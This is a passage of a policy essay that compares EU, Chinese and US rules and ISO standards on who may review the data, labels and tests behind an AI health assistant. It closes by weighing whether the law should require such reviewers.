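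Shared funding makes it harder for one developer to punish a reviewer, though the whole industry could still pressure a body it funds. A review 30 days before release would come too late for most upstream decisions. Ten health app companies could instead fund one panel to review their medication rubrics before training. If one company left after an objection, the panel would lose a tenth of its budget, and the other nine could see why.

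## What laws and standards require

The health company can end its charter with six months' notice, but it can't opt out of a law. The table shows who is named in the main EU and Chinese rules and what those people can do.

| Rule | Whom it names | What they can do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 (data) | Nobody | Nothing | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (oversight) | People who watch a system in use | Override or stop it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
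| EU AI Act, Article 17 (quality management) | Management and staff | Whatever the company decides | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 (general-purpose models) | Copyright holders | Reserve their rights over their own works | August 2025 |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Annotation reviewers, and people whose data a company wants | Approve or reject single labels, and in most cases refuse consent | November 2025 |

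### EU rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Others are part of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. The health assistant would probably belong to the second group if EU law treated it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

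The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the first of these dates by 16 months and the second by a year. According to the law firm Steptoe, the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Articles 10, 14 and 17. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance harder than expected.

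Article 10 covers most upstream decisions about data. The European Commission's *Article 10*, as amended, requires developers to have suitable practices for design choices, data origin, and preparation such as annotation, labelling and cleaning. Developers must also examine the data for harmful biases and identify gaps that would prevent compliance with the Act. The same duties apply to test data, so they also cover part of evaluation.

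If a filter removed the dosing handbooks, their loss might count as one of these gaps. The company would then have to find it and work out how to address it, but an engineer could do both without asking a pharmacist. Article 10 lets the company decide who takes part in this process and gives nobody a right to object or to receive an answer.

It does require developers' practices to cover the assumptions they make about what their data measure, which could still help a reviewer. Suppose a company writes that the label "harmful" measures the risk of injury to patients. A pharmacist who reads this can point out that the annotation instructions define harm as rudeness, and a regulator could ask why nobody noticed the mismatch.

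The Omnibus also moved a rule on sensitive personal data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and widened it. Developers of other AI systems, and organisations that use AI, may now process this data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. The health company might use patients' records to check whether its assistant gives worse advice to people with kidney disease. Article 4a would not give those patients a say in what counts as worse advice.

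The European Commission's *Article 17* comes closer to creating a formal role. It requires developers to have written procedures for labelling, filtering and testing, a system for keeping records, and an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. The company could use this framework to give its pharmacist a right to object to changes in the rubric, or it could give the post-training lead sole responsibility for the rubric and leave the pharmacist out of the framework.

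A draft European standard, prEN 18286, adds some detail. The law firm CMS explains that once the EU formally cites the standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. According to the German technical association VDE, the draft makes top management responsible and calls for defined roles throughout the organisation. This should make it easier to find out who approved a dataset, which Chalkidis often could not do, but defining a manager's role does not create one for reviewers.

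The Act is much more specific about people's roles once a system is in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must build high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. A companion rule, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to competent people. For some biometric identification systems, at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

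Lawmakers specified how many people must check a face match and what authority those people need, but they did not do the same for the labels used to train the system that makes the match.

The EU's AI Act leaves wider participation in design voluntary. Article 95 lists stakeholders' participation among the possible aims of voluntary codes of conduct (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act's explanatory notes suggest involving trade unions, consumer groups, researchers and civil society organisations in design and development (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A patients' group could cite this passage when asking for a seat on a company's panel, but the company could refuse.

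### EU rules for general-purpose models

The health company probably builds on a general-purpose model from another developer. That developer has had its own duties since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer to document how it trained and tested the model and to give the authorities that documentation on request. The developer must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless their models pose systemic risks.

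Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice for meeting these duties. The duties let a regulator question a developer's choices, but they don't require the developer to consult annotators or subject experts such as pharmacists.

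All developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The summary must list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to use their legal rights. A pharmacist could search the list for a site that publishes dosing handbooks. If the site is missing, it may have supplied little text or none, and the developer will already have trained the model.

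Copyright holders have more influence over training data than a pharmacist does. Developers need a policy for identifying and respecting copyright holders' reservations of rights against automated text and data mining. In effect, a publisher can keep its handbooks out of training, at least where the developer relies on the copyright exception for such mining. A pharmacist has no comparable right to have the handbooks included, even if she knows much more than the publisher about what patients need.

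### China's standard for generative AI

China's rules prescribe much more of the daily work. The standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to generative AI services offered to the public. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

Before collecting data from a source, a company must check a random sample. It can't use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collecting the data, the company must check again. Software may do both checks. The standard then requires the company to filter all its training data.

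The annotation rules define people's roles more clearly. Within a task, different people label and review. If a manual check of ordinary training labels finds inaccurate content, the company has to relabel the whole batch. For labels meant to make the model safer, at least one auditor has to review and approve every item. Annotators also need training and must pass an assessment before they start.

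An appendix, for reference only, suggests how to check compliance. People should review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent should be acceptable. Software should also test at least 10 per cent of the data, with a pass mark of 98 per cent. At a minute per item, the manual review takes about 67 hours per type.

With a sample of 4,000, a corpus with a 3 per cent fault rate would almost certainly pass the manual check, and one with a 5 per cent rate would almost certainly fail. But the check covers only content that should not be there, so it would not reveal that a filter had removed the dosing handbooks.

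The standard also requires at least 90 per cent of the model's answers to be free of 31 listed risks. Two of these risks, grossly inaccurate content and content that doesn't help the user, concern services such as medical information. The appendix suggests a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 20 on each of these two risks. If a company writes exactly 2,000 questions and only 40 cover the two medical risks, its assistant could fail all 40, answer the rest acceptably and score 98 per cent. A reviewer with a say over the test could ask for more medical questions or a separate pass mark, but the standard doesn't require the company to give anyone that say.

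Annotation reviewers have power over individual labels, but the state has already decided much of what counts as a risk. Its list starts with violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power and harming the national image. It also covers discrimination, defamation and danger to people's health. The annotation rules give reviewers no way to challenge a category, so they have no influence over what the labels mean.

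A companion standard covers annotation in more detail. The 2024 draft in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) assigns the jobs of annotator, reviewer, arbitrator and supervisor to separate people. The arbitrator would make the final decision when annotators disagree, though the organisation running the project would still write the rules. China issued the final version, *Cybersecurity Technology Generative AI Data Annotation Security Specification* (2025), in April 2025, and it may differ from the draft.

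People outside the company have some influence over the training data. A company generally needs a person's consent to train on their personal information, and separate consent if the information is sensitive, unless the law provides another ground. It must also put someone in charge of intellectual property, accept intellectual property complaints, and update its policy in response. As in Europe, the clearest rights belong to people whose data or works the company wants to use.

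How strictly these rules bind companies is less clear. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, but Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, says such standards become obligations in practice when regulators rely on them. The standard's introduction says it supports the system under which companies register their AI services with the government. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, written about an earlier draft, links the labelling rules to Article 8 of binding regulations from 2023. CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

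### American audits

American proposals rely more on outside auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. The value of these audits to a reviewer will depend on what the auditors have to judge. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its own safety plan could confirm that it ran its drug-interaction test on the promised date. To judge whether the test was good, the auditor would need to see the questions, the rubric and some of the answers, and have permission to criticise them. In either case, the auditor has a say in the next rubric only if the company has to act on the findings.

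California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself in some lawsuits. A certifier could use this leverage to demand better data or tests, or it could accept paperwork alone. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. That might improve the auditors, but registration wouldn't entitle anyone to see a developer's data mixture.

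The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 provides for an outside auditor or evaluator but doesn't give them access to training data or power over a test. Those rights would have to come from an agreement with each company, like the one between Anthropic and METR.

### What certification shows

A company can also adopt an international standard and, in some cases, pay an outside body to certify that it complies. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for AI. A company that follows it assigns responsibilities, assesses how its systems affect people, and gives staff a way to report concerns. The standard also includes controls for the quality, origin and preparation of data. A company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

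The ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning covers ways to measure quality, requirements for managing it, a process that includes labelling, and governance by senior management. Measures of accuracy and completeness would help a pharmacist describe what is wrong with a dataset, but would not help her decide whether to count an accurate answer as harmful because it is frightening.

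An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found the company's management system in order. It doesn't show that a particular model gives safe advice, or that anyone with medical knowledge reviewed the rubric. The company could follow a clear procedure for every change to the rubric weights and still cut the kidney item from 5 points to 1.

### Should the law require a reviewer?

The best argument for making a role mandatory is that companies can't drop it when it becomes inconvenient. If the health company ignored its own charter, the panel could complain or resign, but if the law required the role, a regulator could order the company to comply or fine it. Gaube and colleagues also point out that organisations have to deliberately appoint and train people to oversee running systems. The same is probably true of upstream review, which is easier to skip because no patient is waiting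 for an answer.

A legal requirement would also prevent rivals from gaining an advantage by skipping review. The charter's panel costs $60,000 a year and can delay a change for ten working days, so a competitor without one saves money and releases updates sooner. However, the same requirement can burden small companies far more than large ones. The panel would take 3 per cent of a start-up's $2 million budget but 0.006 per cent of a $1 billion budget. Article 17 already lets companies adapt their quality management to their size, and the Omnibus makes this explicit for companies somewhat above the usual limit for small and medium-sized businesses.

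The first objection to a legal requirement is that it would be too rigid. A law that gives reviewers rights over "annotation guidelines" might not cover the prompt of an LLM judge, even if the prompt now serves the same purpose. Lawmakers could write broader rules and leave the details to technical standards, but the EU's recent experience shows how late such standards can arrive.

The EU has also weakened a simpler requirement about people. The original Act obliged companies to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Since the Omnibus, companies only have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge. According to the EU, companies and others had reported that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones most. They could easily raise the same objection to a general duty to appoint reviewers.

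The other danger is compliance only on paper. Under the Chinese appendix, inspectors check at least 10 sets of records to confirm that annotators and reviewers are different people. This is easy to verify, but it doesn't show that the reviewers read anything. Approving 50,000 safety labels at 20 seconds each takes about 278 hours. If the logs show that one auditor approved them all in a day, almost none were properly reviewed, even though they all have the required approval.

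Nobody can yet measure how the EU's high-risk rules affect decisions about data, labels and tests, because the rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A narrow requirement seems more promising than a general one. For systems that give medical advice, lawmakers could add a sentence to Article 17 requiring the accountability framework to name who may object to changes in data, labels and tests, what those people see beforehand, and who must respond to their objections. The company would still choose the people and the procedure.

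An inspector could then ask for the dated drafts, the objections and the written replies, and talk to the pharmacist without her manager in the room. A company that wanted to comply only on paper could still fake these records, but it would have to invent objections and replies as well as a job title, and the pharmacist could tell the inspector that she had never seen them.
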